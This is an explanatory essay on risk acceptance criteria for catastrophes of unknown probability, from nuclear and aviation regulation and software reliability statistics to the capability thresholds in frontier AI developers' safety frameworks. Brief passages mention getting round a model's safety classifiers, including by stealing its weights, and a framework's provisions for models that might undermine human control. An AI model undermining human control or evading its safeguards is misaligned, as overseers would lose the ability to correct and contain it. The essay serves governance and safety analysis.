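# Risk acceptance criteria for catastrophes whose probability cannot be estimated

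## What a risk acceptance criterion is and the forms it takes

A risk acceptance criterion is a stated condition under which a risk is tolerable and an activity may go ahead. Regulators of nuclear power, shipping, aviation and spaceflight all use them, and the best known are numerical limits. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung note in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) that in US aviation, a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should have a probability of no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Such a limit is useful only if somebody can estimate the probability. For some catastrophes nobody can do so reliably, but decisions about the activities that might cause them must still be made.

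At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen makers of advanced AI systems committed to setting thresholds at which severe risks from their models would be intolerable without adequate safeguards. They were free to define those thresholds by what a model can do, the estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model. The form of a threshold matters because it determines what evidence could stop a release.

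### Risk, residual risk and the comparison

ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide from two international standards bodies for people who draft other standards, defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm. A hazard is a potential source of harm. A tank of chlorine is a hazard whatever its owner does, but the risk depends on how likely the tank is to leak, how many people live downwind and whether they could get away in time. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are in place. ISO/IEC assume that every product carries some, so the guide defines "safe" as free of risk that is not tolerable. A tolerable risk is one that people accept in a given context, based on the current values of society. Calling a product safe therefore requires a criterion for which risks are tolerable.

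ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), defines risk more broadly, as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, so a windfall counts as well as a loss. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) take the stages of the process from ISO 31000 but prefer the ISO/IEC guide for content, because that guide focuses on harm to people. The narrower definition is more useful for catastrophes.

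In outline, an organisation first sets its criteria, then identifies what could go wrong and analyses how likely and how bad each outcome is. It then compares the result with the criteria, which ISO calls risk evaluation. If the risk doesn't meet the criteria, the organisation adds safeguards, works out the residual risk and compares again, until the risk meets them or the organisation drops the activity. Setting the criterion first matters because anyone who picks it after seeing the estimate can pick one that the estimate meets. ISO also tells organisations to keep their criteria under review and amend them if necessary, which is sensible for a factory that learns from its accidents but less reassuring where one company writes the criterion, makes the estimate and wants to launch the product.

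All of this assumes that there is something to compare. ISO concedes that highly uncertain events can be hard to quantify, which can be a problem when the consequences are severe, and it recommends combining techniques. Doing so may well improve the analysis, but it leaves open what the organisation should do at the comparison step if the analysis produces no figure.

### The F/N diagram and the three zones

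Engineers who can estimate frequencies often plot the risk of large accidents on an F/N diagram. The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows the yearly frequency, F, with each mark on either axis ten times the one before. The height of the curve at any N is the combined frequency of all accidents that kill N or more people. If a plant has a fatal accident once in a thousand years on average, and one that kills a hundred or more people once in a million years, its curve falls from one in a thousand at N = 1 to one in a million at N = 100.

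To turn the diagram into a criterion, a regulator draws a line that the curve must stay below:

F(N) ≤ L / N^α

Here L is the highest tolerable frequency of accidents with at least one death, and α sets how steeply the line falls. An accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer if α = 1 and a hundred times rarer if α = 2. TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* explains that a steep line favours designs with less potential for the largest accidents. The common version has two such lines. Risk above the upper line is intolerable, risk below the lower line is broadly acceptable, and the operator must reduce risk between them as far as is reasonably practicable. Catastrophes are at the far right of the chart, where there are the fewest past accidents from which to estimate the height of the curve.

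British nuclear policy supplied an influential version of this three-way division. In 1986, in a report on the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, Sir Frank Layfield recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) publish guidelines on tolerable levels of risk. The result was HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1992), first issued in 1988. Under its tests a risk may be so great that the regulator refuses it altogether, or so small that no further precaution is necessary. Anything in between must come down to a level "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. HSE chose the word "tolerable" with some care. To tolerate a risk is to live with it for the sake of a benefit while keeping it under review and reducing it further where possible; an acceptable risk is one that people take more or less as it stands. (ISO/IEC treat the two words as synonyms.)

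The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which now oversees British nuclear sites, gives figures for the boundaries. In its *Risk-informed regulatory decision-making* (2024), a person's risk of death from accidents at a site is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in 1,000,000 a year. For accidents that kill 100 people or more, the boundaries are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10 million a year, which can be plotted as two points at N = 100 on an F/N diagram. For comparison with the individual figures, HSE noted that more than 5,000 people a year were then dying on British roads, roughly 1 in 10,000 of the population, and that the chance of dying in a fire or explosion from gas at home was about 1 in a million.

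ALARP is a legal duty that applies in all three zones, while most of the numerical boundaries are policy, which inspectors use to decide where to look hardest. Under ALARP, an operator must take a safety measure unless the money, time or trouble it requires is grossly disproportionate to the risk it averts. ONR has no formula for "grossly" and judges case by case, though it starts from evidence to the Sizewell inquiry that suggested a factor of ten for high risks. HSE's *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001) valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million. On those two figures, an operator would have to take a measure that would prevent one death unless it cost more than about £10 million.

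Although risks above the upper boundary are called "unacceptable", ONR can let a plant run above it if no reasonably practicable improvement exists in the short term and the operator has a clear plan to reduce the risk. A store of hazardous material, for example, cannot simply be switched off. ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), a consultation draft, keeps the same figures but renames the lower boundary the "regulatory focus level" and tells inspectors not to view it as a target.

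Part of the scheme works without a probability. ONR expects operators to begin from relevant good practice, meaning standards of control it already recognises as satisfying the law. An inspector can check a plant against these standards without knowing the chance of a meltdown. HSE wanted stricter measures as uncertainty grows, and at times more attention to the consequences of a hazard than to its likelihood. But good practice comes from experience with similar plants, which a new technology lacks. And without an estimate of the harm averted, it is hard to judge which costs are disproportionate.

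### One hazard, three criteria

ALARP is itself a risk acceptance criterion, and Koessler and colleagues list others, such as use of the best available technology or the consent of the people affected. Three further forms are candidates where the probability of catastrophe is in doubt. They are easiest to tell apart when all three address the same hazard. Suppose that a person with no laboratory training uses an AI system to make a pathogen, which goes on to kill at least 1,000 people. With invented figures, the criteria might read:

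| Form | Example |
|---|---|
| Capability trigger | If the system can guide a person with no laboratory training through every step of making a lethal, transmissible pathogen, the developer must apply its strictest safeguards before release. |
| Probability target | The developer may release the system only if, with safeguards in place, it adds no more than 1 in 100,000 to the yearly probability that such a pathogen kills 1,000 people or more. |
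| Expert elicitation | The developer may release the system only if twelve outside specialists, each answering separately under a published procedure, give a median estimate below 1 in 100,000 for that added probability, with no single estimate above 1 in 1,000. |

A capability trigger, which developers often call a capability threshold, contains no probability. It is the most common form in developers' safety frameworks, according to *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies. The Forum adds that capabilities are easier to measure than risk. Whoever sets the trigger has still judged beforehand that a system with this capability is too dangerous without the safeguards and tolerable with them. The test checks only for the capability, so the conclusion that the residual risk is tolerable rests on that earlier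 judgement. The Forum accepts that a trigger on its own may miss how people would use a system after release.

A probability target, or risk threshold, sets a limit on the residual risk itself. To apply one, the developer needs a risk model, which describes the steps from hazard to harm and gives a probability or rate for each. For the pathogen, the model must cover how many people would try, how much further they would get with the system's help than without it, and how often a finished pathogen would spread. Koessler and colleagues consider such targets more principled than capability triggers but harder to evaluate reliably.

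Expert elicitation is a structured procedure for obtaining and combining experts' probability judgements. The example requires the panel's median answer to be below 1 in 100,000, the same figure used in the probability target, whether or not any calculation supports that answer. There will be an answer as long as the experts are willing to give one. An outsider can check who sat on the panel and what they answered, but it is much harder to check whether their answers were any good.

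### Why the probability may be missing

Some catastrophes have never happened, or have happened too rarely for anyone to estimate a rate. ONR observes that there is usually little historical experience of rare, severe accidents, which can make their risks very difficult to quantify precisely. HSE declined to treat absence of evidence of risk as evidence of its absence, though it allowed that a persistent lack of evidence, after thorough efforts to find some, may indicate that the risk is absent. A clean record is weak evidence of safety, and only a very long one could support a probability as small as 1 in a million.

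Without a record, analysts turn to a risk model, but they may disagree about it. Suppose that a death in a given year requires three steps in a row, and that competent people put the probability of each step anywhere between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100. The probability of all three then ranges from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in a million. On ONR's scale for individual risk, the first figure is ten times the unacceptable boundary and the second is at the edge of the broadly acceptable zone. Specialists call this uncertainty epistemic, because it comes from lack of knowledge, and distinguish it from aleatory uncertainty, the chance variation in the events themselves. Research can in principle reduce epistemic uncertainty, but for the most capable AI systems, Ziosi and colleagues find a notable lack of stable scientific consensus, which they attribute to the pace of technological change.

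Even a model that everyone accepts covers only the scenarios its makers thought of. ISO/IEC reflect this limit by explaining "safe" as protected from recognised hazards. The calculated total risk leaves out any path to disaster that nobody listed, so it can be too low even when every figure in it is right. Unlike disagreement among experts, a missing scenario gives no warning that something may be wrong. The Frontier Model Forum lists unprecedented failure modes among the reasons risk limits are harder to set for AI than for aviation, where engineers understand how aircraft fail.

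Unlike a natural hazard, a terrorist can look for the weakest safeguard and change plans when the defender fixes it, so the success rate of past attacks is a poor guide to future ones. For this reason, ONR holds that the planned acts of an "intelligent adversary" do not lend themselves to numerical estimation in the way that many safety concerns do, and it does not use its three-zone framework for security decisions. It relies instead on qualitative judgements: the state's assessment of current threats, how attractive and vulnerable the targets are, what material is at stake and how bad the consequences could be. ONR's figures of 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000,000 are for accidents, so it would not apply them to the nuclear equivalent of somebody making the pathogen in the example on purpose.

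A criterion constrains a decision only if some possible finding would forbid the activity, and it is checkable if an outsider with access to the evidence could make that finding. A regulator with a probability target but no reliable estimate can refuse permission until one exists, which may mean refusing permanently. It can also accept a figure based on someone's judgement, but then it is relying on expert elicitation without the formal procedure. A capability trigger can still be applied, but it depends on what the system can do and does not measure the size of the risk. A panel can still produce a number, though the number may be worthless. Biosafety officers, earthquake engineers and climate scientists have all had to consider, in some version, which of these forms, if any, still constrains a decision when the probability is missing. AI developers face the same question with much less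 experience.

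## Why testing and the past record cannot establish very small probabilities

We can estimate how often something fails by trying it many times and counting the failures. Even if it never fails, the number of trials puts an upper limit on the failure probability. For catastrophes, that limit is usually far too high to be useful.

### The rule of three

Suppose that each trial fails with probability p, and that the trials are independent, so the result of one has no bearing on the next. The probability of n trials in a row without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean run would take remarkable luck. By convention, the 95% upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would have had a 5% chance:

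(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms turns this into n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, and ln 0.05 is very nearly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p. So np ≈ 3, and

p ≈ 3/n

*Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug safety specialists apply the rule of three to side effects that nobody in a trial suffered. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a given reaction, the trial rules out only frequencies above about 3 in 1,500, or 1 in 500.

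To support a bound of 1 in 10,000 per trial, a tester needs 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 46,000 for 99% confidence. The rule works for hours as well as trials. Aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour would take about three billion failure-free hours, which is some 340,000 years for one machine running day and night. For a catastrophe that would affect the whole world there is only one specimen, and a century without one gives an upper bound of 3 in 100 a year. That is no reason to think the risk is 3% a year, only that the record cannot exclude it. (Seismologists have a similar problem with earthquakes rarer than their records.)

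These figures assume that the tests resemble real use, that the tester notices every failure and that p stays the same. A red team's thousand unsuccessful attempts to break an AI system's safeguards do not meet the first assumption, because later attackers will not pick their methods at random from the same list.

Testing is much better at refuting a small probability than at supporting one. Suppose the target for a system is one failure in a billion hours, and an inspector tests it for a thousand hours. A system that met the target would have only a one-in-a-million chance of failing during the test, so if it failed, the inspector could safely conclude that it misses the target. But a system that fails once in a million hours, a thousand times too often, would pass the same test 99.9% of the time.

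### Looking for shortcuts in software

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993), written at NASA, examines this problem for aircraft control software. It considers a maximum failure probability of one in a billion over a ten-hour flight, which is ten times stricter than one in a billion per hour. A system that just met this requirement would run for more than 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, but budgets rarely allow more than ten copies.

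Programmers fix the faults they find, so the trend of improvement might be used to estimate reliability without the full hours of testing. Butler and Finelli tried this on data from an earlier experiment with six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 98% to below 0.1% as six bugs were removed. If that trend continued, 23 bugs would have to be removed before the program met the requirement, and the 23rd would take 340,000 years to appear. For the other five programs, the corresponding wait ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that returns diminish because the faults that cause failures most often tend to appear first, leaving those that rarely cause them. They cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error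 only once in 5,000 years of running.

Redundancy in software gives a very small calculated probability of failure if the versions fail independently, but the evidence is against independence. Suppose three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system uses the majority output. If each version fails once in a million executions, and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in a trillion executions. At one execution a second, that is about 1 in 100 million per hour. Butler and Finelli calculate that without independence the hourly figure could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than independent programs would have. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that some inputs are harder than others, so different programmers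 get the same ones wrong.

A longer test might not expose the problem. Suppose that each version fails once in 100,000 hours and that two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably produce no joint failure. A tester who concluded from this that the versions fail independently would calculate a joint failure rate more than 300 times too low.

Butler and Finelli accept that one kind of system can be tested, one that receives inputs rarely but processes them fast. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the million-year programme shrinks to 16 months. Testing flight controls can't be shortened this way, because they process ten or more inputs a second. Cheaper computing has since made very long simulated tests feasible for more systems. But in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a look back at their earlier article, Littlewood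 and Strigini (2011) point out that such tests leave doubt about whether the simulation is faithful and whether the checking program recognises every failure.

### What a clean run promises about the next one

The best-known result in the 1993 article is Bayesian: it treats probability as a degree of belief, which an observer holds beforehand (the prior) and revises on seeing evidence. Littlewood and Strigini start with an observer who has no idea of the failure rate and treats every value as equally plausible. After t₀ hours without a failure, this observer's probability that the system will survive another t hours is

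t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for t₀ hours without failure has an even chance of running for another t₀ hours without failure. After a thousand failure-free hours, the chance of another ten thousand is 1 in 11, and the chance of another million is about 1 in 1,000. To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, an observer must first see a billion hours without failure.

Littlewood and Strigini admit that nobody is quite this ignorant. So they asked what an engineer must believe before a test to conclude, after a thousand hours without failure, that the system has an even chance of lasting a million hours. In one of their two examples, the engineer must already have put that chance at 46%, and in the other at just under 50%. The test adds almost nothing to the engineer's confidence, so the engineer has to justify the prior belief in some other way.

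One source of evidence about a new system is the record of the method used to develop it. If the method has produced n sufficiently reliable systems in n attempts, an observer with no other knowledge should put the chance of another success at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes in ten attempts, the chance that the next system falls short is still 1 in 12. A mathematical proof can be much stronger evidence, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining such evidence supports somewhat stronger claims, but not claims several orders of magnitude stronger. A team that had built an ultra-reliable system would not know it until the system had been in use for a very long time.

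The limit on the reliability anyone can claim for software depends on the system and the evidence available. Some later writers took the article to set a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000 per demand, but Littlewood and Strigini reject this reading.

### How aviation keeps a target it cannot test

The aviation figure starts from a goal of less than one accident per 10 million flight-hours caused by all of an aircraft's systems combined. According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, a typical large aircraft has perhaps 100 failure conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing the total equally among them gives each a limit of one in a billion per flight-hour. The US Federal Aviation Administration's (FAA) *System Design and Analysis* (2024) applies this figure to "catastrophic" failure conditions, those that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of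 the aircraft.

Engineers calculate very small failure probabilities for hardware by multiplication. They measure how often individual parts fail, which takes a manageable amount of testing, and work out which combinations of failures would be fatal. In one FAA example, a hidden fault is present at most a thousandth of the time and a second part fails once in a million hours, so the two coincide at most once in a billion hours. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent. Butler and Finelli think that assumption is reasonable, though not provable, for physical faults in parts with separate housings and power supplies. A design mistake is different because every copy of the part contains it.

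A calculated probability of catastrophe within the FAA's limit is part of the evidence for a design's safety, but it may not be enough. The FAA also requires that no single failure can cause a catastrophe, with narrow exceptions. An inspector can apply that rule without knowing any probabilities.

The FAA accepts "development assurance" for complex software because nobody can test every state the system might enter. The industry standard, DO-178C, assigns each piece of software a level from A to E according to the worst effect its failure could have. The level determines how the developer must write requirements, review code, run tests and keep records, and how much of the checking someone other than the author must do. At level A, for software whose failure could be catastrophic, the tests must show that each condition in every decision in the code can by itself change that decision's outcome.

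DO-178C does not assign a failure rate to any of its software levels. A 1992 draft of its predecessor, DO-178B, quoted by Littlewood and Strigini, explained that the available methods for estimating the probability of software errors could not be trusted to the degree required. DO-178C contains a similar statement about methods that predict reliability from features of the code or its development, which *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes.

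Littlewood and Strigini say that aviation demands a very low probability and then, because nobody can prove it, certifies the software by some other, insufficient method. Defenders of the system have since cited their work to argue that regulators are right not to ask for a number nobody can demonstrate. Littlewood and Strigini reply that somebody still has to show which practices lead to few enough accidents, and that the industry has collected little evidence on this. In their view, good practice is evidence that the software may contain no faults at all, but not evidence for any particular failure rate. Auditors can check compliance with the software rule, for example by finding that a developer skipped a review, but passing the audit does not establish a probability of one in a billion.

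The FAA also exempts certain evacuation equipment from the probability requirement, because too many factors can lead to an evacuation for anyone to calculate the probability of one. It requires particular design features or reliability demonstrations instead. The FAA also considers it infeasible to quantify errors by crews and mechanics. So even in aviation, which has the best-known numerical target, the target covers only the risks that engineers know how to calculate.

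### When the argument is less reliable than its answer

A calculation can produce a probability far smaller than any test could support. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano, in a talk at Oxford, put the chance of disaster from black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, at less than 1 in 10^40. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, explain why such a number cannot be taken at face value. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the argument behind the estimate is sound. Then

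P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe X if its argument A is sound. Suppose this probability is one in a billion, the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe if it is flawed is also 1 in 1,000. The case where the argument is sound then contributes just under one in a billion to the total probability of catastrophe, and the case where it is flawed contributes one in a million. The total is about a thousand times the reported figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

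The 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is, if anything, too low. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that the top ones do, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The flaw may be in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7.

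An earlier collider, at Brookhaven in New York, provides a closer example. Physicists feared that it might create a hypothetical form of matter that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the chance below 2 in a billion per year of operation, partly because cosmic rays have produced similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the stars. The argument had about 30 steps, and if each had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error was 0.3%. The argument also did not account for the fact that nobody would be left to notice if such a disaster had happened here, which makes Earth's survival weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected bound was still reassuring, at less than one in a trillion per year.

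A flaw in an ordinary estimate might just as easily mean that the true risk is lower, but an estimate of one in a billion has almost no room below it. A more serious difficulty is that the result depends heavily on P(X|not A), and Ord and colleagues concede that we have very little idea what value to give it. If it is one in a million instead of one in a thousand, the total in the example falls to about two in a billion, only twice the reported figure. The formula is therefore a poor way to get a better estimate, but it does show that anyone who relies on a very small number also needs a reason to think that catastrophe is unlikely even if the argument fails.

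If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is only 1 in a million. The safety analysis for the Large Hadron Collider layered its arguments in this way. It argued that any black holes the collider produced should decay. If they didn't, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have revealed any danger. If that argument failed too, the survival of dense stars would limit how fast the black holes could grow. But scientists with the same training can share a mistake, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did, so the chance that two such arguments are both flawed is probably higher than 1 in a million.

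### What can justify a smaller number

Knowledge of a system's structure can establish very small probabilities that testing cannot, provided the structure is simple enough to know. For example, the chance of matching six numbers drawn from 49 is about 1 in 14 million. This number follows from how the lottery machine works, so nobody needs 42 million draws to establish it.

Conservative Bayesian inference combines such knowledge with test results. It grew partly out of the licensing of Britain's Sizewell B reactor, where the software that shuts the reactor down was originally meant to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. The experts could not agree that the evidence supported this, so the regulators accepted 1 in 1,000, partly because a simpler backup system could provide more of the protection. (Later tests supported that figure.) At one stage the reasoning seemed to be that people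 who were fairly confident of 1 in 10,000 could treat 1 in 1,000 as certain. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*, worked out when that reasoning is legitimate.

Suppose an expert has confidence 1 − x that the failure probability is no higher than y, and will say nothing more. The worst case that fits this belief is a failure probability of exactly y if the expert is right and of 1 if the expert is wrong. The overall probability of failure is then

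(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

The flawed-argument formula is very demanding when failure is assumed to be certain if the argument is unsound. An expert who believes the probability of failure is 1 in 10,000 must be 99.91% confident of that belief to treat 1 in 1,000 as a safe upper estimate.

Tests help a great deal here because they quickly rule out the worst case. Bishop and colleagues give the example of an expert who is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 1 in 2,000. Before any testing, the conservative figure is about 1 in 95. After only 50 failure-free demands, it is about 1 in 1,700. The rule of three, which uses no prior belief, gives an upper bound of 6 in 100 from the same 50 tests. But however long testing continues, the conservative figure never falls below the expert's original 1 in 2,000.

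To claim a lower probability, the expert has to believe that the system might have no faults. After a thousand clean demands, an expert who is 90% sure of this can claim about 1 in 31,000, while one who is only 10% sure can claim about 1 in 2,400. Both have the same test results, so the difference comes entirely from the prior.

The method also needs tests that represent real use and a checker that catches every failure. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) shows that if an assessor doubts that the tests are independent, a long enough run without failures can eventually lower confidence, since tests that repeat one another would also produce such a run. The exception is again a system that may be free of faults. The method is also not guaranteed to reduce the number of tests. An example in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections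 of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), with a bound of 1 in 10,000, still requires between 47,000 and 52,000 demands without a failure.

Bishop and colleagues think an expert might reasonably believe that a system is free of faults if it does something simple, has a simple design and has passed some formal verification. A reactor's shutdown system may meet that description, but software that everyone expects to fail sometimes, such as a large AI model, does not.

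## Capability triggers in AI developers' safety frameworks

The main attraction of a capability trigger is that a developer can test whether an AI system has the capability. A few weeks of testing may well show whether a system can help somebody rescue a failed virus culture, whereas no test of reasonable length could establish a one-in-a-million probability of catastrophe. However, several steps separate the test from the decision to release the system, and a mistake at any of them can make the result meaningless.

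### From threat model to decision

The process starts with a threat model, an account of who might cause what harm and by what route. In one example from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), people with no more than, say, an undergraduate science degree use an AI system to make and deploy a chemical or biological weapon. The developer then describes the capability that would make the threat real. For this threat, Anthropic describes the ability to "significantly help" such people create or obtain weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, a level it calls CB-1.

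Developers cannot test for CB-1 directly, because someone would have to make the weapon. They use proxies instead, such as questions about laboratory technique, planning exercises that specialists grade, and work with harmless organisms. A model may do well on the questions and still be little help in the laboratory. It may also do badly because the testers failed to elicit its full capability. Anthropic (2026) admitted in a review of its policy's first year that some tests had left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step.

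The framework then needs a rule for deciding whether the model has the capability. A successful test demonstrates the capability, but a failed test doesn't rule it out, because better elicitation might have produced a success. The rule therefore also has to cover unclear results. If the developer must strengthen its safeguards only once tests demonstrate the capability, an unclear result allows release with the existing safeguards. If the developer must strengthen them unless it can rule the capability out, an unclear result requires stronger safeguards.

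A model that crosses the threshold needs stronger safeguards. For CB-1, Anthropic uses classifiers (separate AI models that scan conversations and block dangerous ones), checks users who want exemptions, pays outsiders who find ways around the safeguards, and protects the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) from theft. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model without the classifiers.

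Finally, someone decides whether the assessment is adequate and whether to proceed. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on both. The trigger constrains them only if they are barred from proceeding with a model that has the capability but lacks the safeguards. Anthropic's policy has changed considerably on this point.

### Anthropic's policy since 2023

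According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic published the first policy of this kind in September 2023. The policy used fixed AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on the biosafety levels that set laboratory precautions for different organisms. Each ASL had a list of required controls, and a model that crossed a capability threshold needed the controls for the next level.

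The first version also had a numerical safety margin. Anthropic wanted its tests to give warning while a model was still a factor of six below the threshold in "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in training methods. A year later, it reported that it had not designed its tests in one area to establish this margin, and that it could not confidently predict the margin with its techniques. Version 2.0 (October 2024) dropped both the numerical margin and the list of tests chosen in advance, and instead required Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold.

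Anthropic reasonably argued that its best tests changed often and that a fixed list could miss a new risk or set off the trigger too early. But outsiders, who can easily establish that a model scored above a published line, would find it much harder to establish that a model is not "sufficiently far" from one.

The central promise lasted longer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risks below acceptable levels, whatever competitors did. Anthropic first applied the third safety level in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4. It could no longer clearly rule out that the model could help a novice make a weapon, though it had not established that the model could do so.

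Anthropic completely rewrote its policy in version 3.0, released in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development, and quoted an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy presents unilateral pauses as a collective action problem. According to the policy, a careful developer that stops while careless ones continue lets them set the pace and loses its chance to do safety research on the most advanced systems.

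The new policy therefore lists two sets of measures for each threshold: those Anthropic plans for itself and expects to achieve whatever others do, and those it thinks the whole industry should take, which it cannot promise to follow alone. For CB-1 the two sets are nearly the same, because Anthropic expects to meet the industry standard continuously. They differ much more for AI systems that can automate AI research. The industry recommendations for these systems include protection against any insider, even the chief executive, and security at roughly the fourth of five levels defined by the research organisation RAND. Anthropic's own plan consists of ambitious security research; logs of all critical development work, which AI will search for problems; systematic checks on Claude's behaviour; and an internal team better at finding flaws in its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look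 for them.

In its industry recommendations, Anthropic asks developers for a "strong argument" that, for example, individual users and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. It doesn't prescribe a list of controls because it found specific lists too rigid for future models. It concedes that parties may have very different views of what makes a good risk assessment, and would like third parties to judge the arguments. A strong argument is close to what engineers call a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Anthropic's policy sets no standard for how strong the argument must be.

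Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. If it is about to have a model that can automate AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make the strong argument or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the argument, it will delay until its own safeguards are at least as good. Both conditions depend on private information about other companies, and Anthropic accepts that it will often have too little to know whether they apply. The policy allows but does not require it to pause in other circumstances.

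GovAI thought that, on balance, being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments a company would not follow. It also worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and noted that the new system still relies largely on Anthropic's reports about itself. Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July 2026, and version 3.4 was still in force in November.

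### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, with four risk tiers: low, medium, high and critical. The April 2025 version kept only the top two. A model was High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open up new ones. OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A High model needed adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needed them during development, because it could do damage before any customer used it.

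OpenAI has repeatedly treated a model as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule that out. In July 2025 it classified ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as High in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm. In February 2026 it classified GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, as High in cybersecurity on the same basis.

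Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in September 2025, set them for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and AI research, and took a more exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. As a safety margin, the laboratory also set "alert thresholds" that models would reach before the critical levels. When Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for weapons in August 2025, Google DeepMind took precautions without deciding that the model had reached the critical level.

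The companies' triggers for similar threats differ quite a lot:

| Developer and version | Biological weapons | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Significantly helps people with basic technical training to make known weapons. A higher trigger covers novel weapons. | Could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation. |
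| OpenAI, April 2025 | High: gives novices meaningful help with known threats. Critical: enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. | High: equivalent to giving every researcher a very capable mid-career engineer as an assistant. Critical: a superhuman research agent, or a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months. |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Gives people with low to medium resources enough uplift to add expected harm on a severe scale. | Speeds up AI progress substantially compared with historical rates, or could automate any Google team that works on improving AI, at comparable cost. |

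Google DeepMind's trigger for weapons refers to expected harm, which is probability multiplied by severity, so a tester who took it literally would need a risk model. For AI research, OpenAI's numerical trigger is a fivefold speed-up in progress and Anthropic's is a twofold one, so a threefold speed-up could meet Anthropic's trigger but not OpenAI's.

### "Significantly help" and a doubled rate of progress

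Anthropic's policy contains both a vague trigger and a numerical one, and the company has recently had to apply both.

The policy does not put a number on "significantly." A developer could in principle do so by measuring uplift, the increase in a person's chance of completing a harmful task when they use an AI system. For instance, the trigger might be a rise from 5% to 20% in the share of novices who complete a set of laboratory tasks. Without such a figure, two assessors could look at the same trial and reach opposite conclusions without either misreading the policy.

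This matters less for CB-1 because Anthropic now treats its leading models as having reached it. They include Claude Opus 5.5, according to its system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) of September 2026. The question is still open for the next threshold, CB-2, which concerns novel weapons whose effects could match or exceed those of COVID-19. The main barrier is now the scarcity of experts. A model reaches CB-2 if a team that has millions of dollars and includes recent PhDs could use it to do work for which they would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists.

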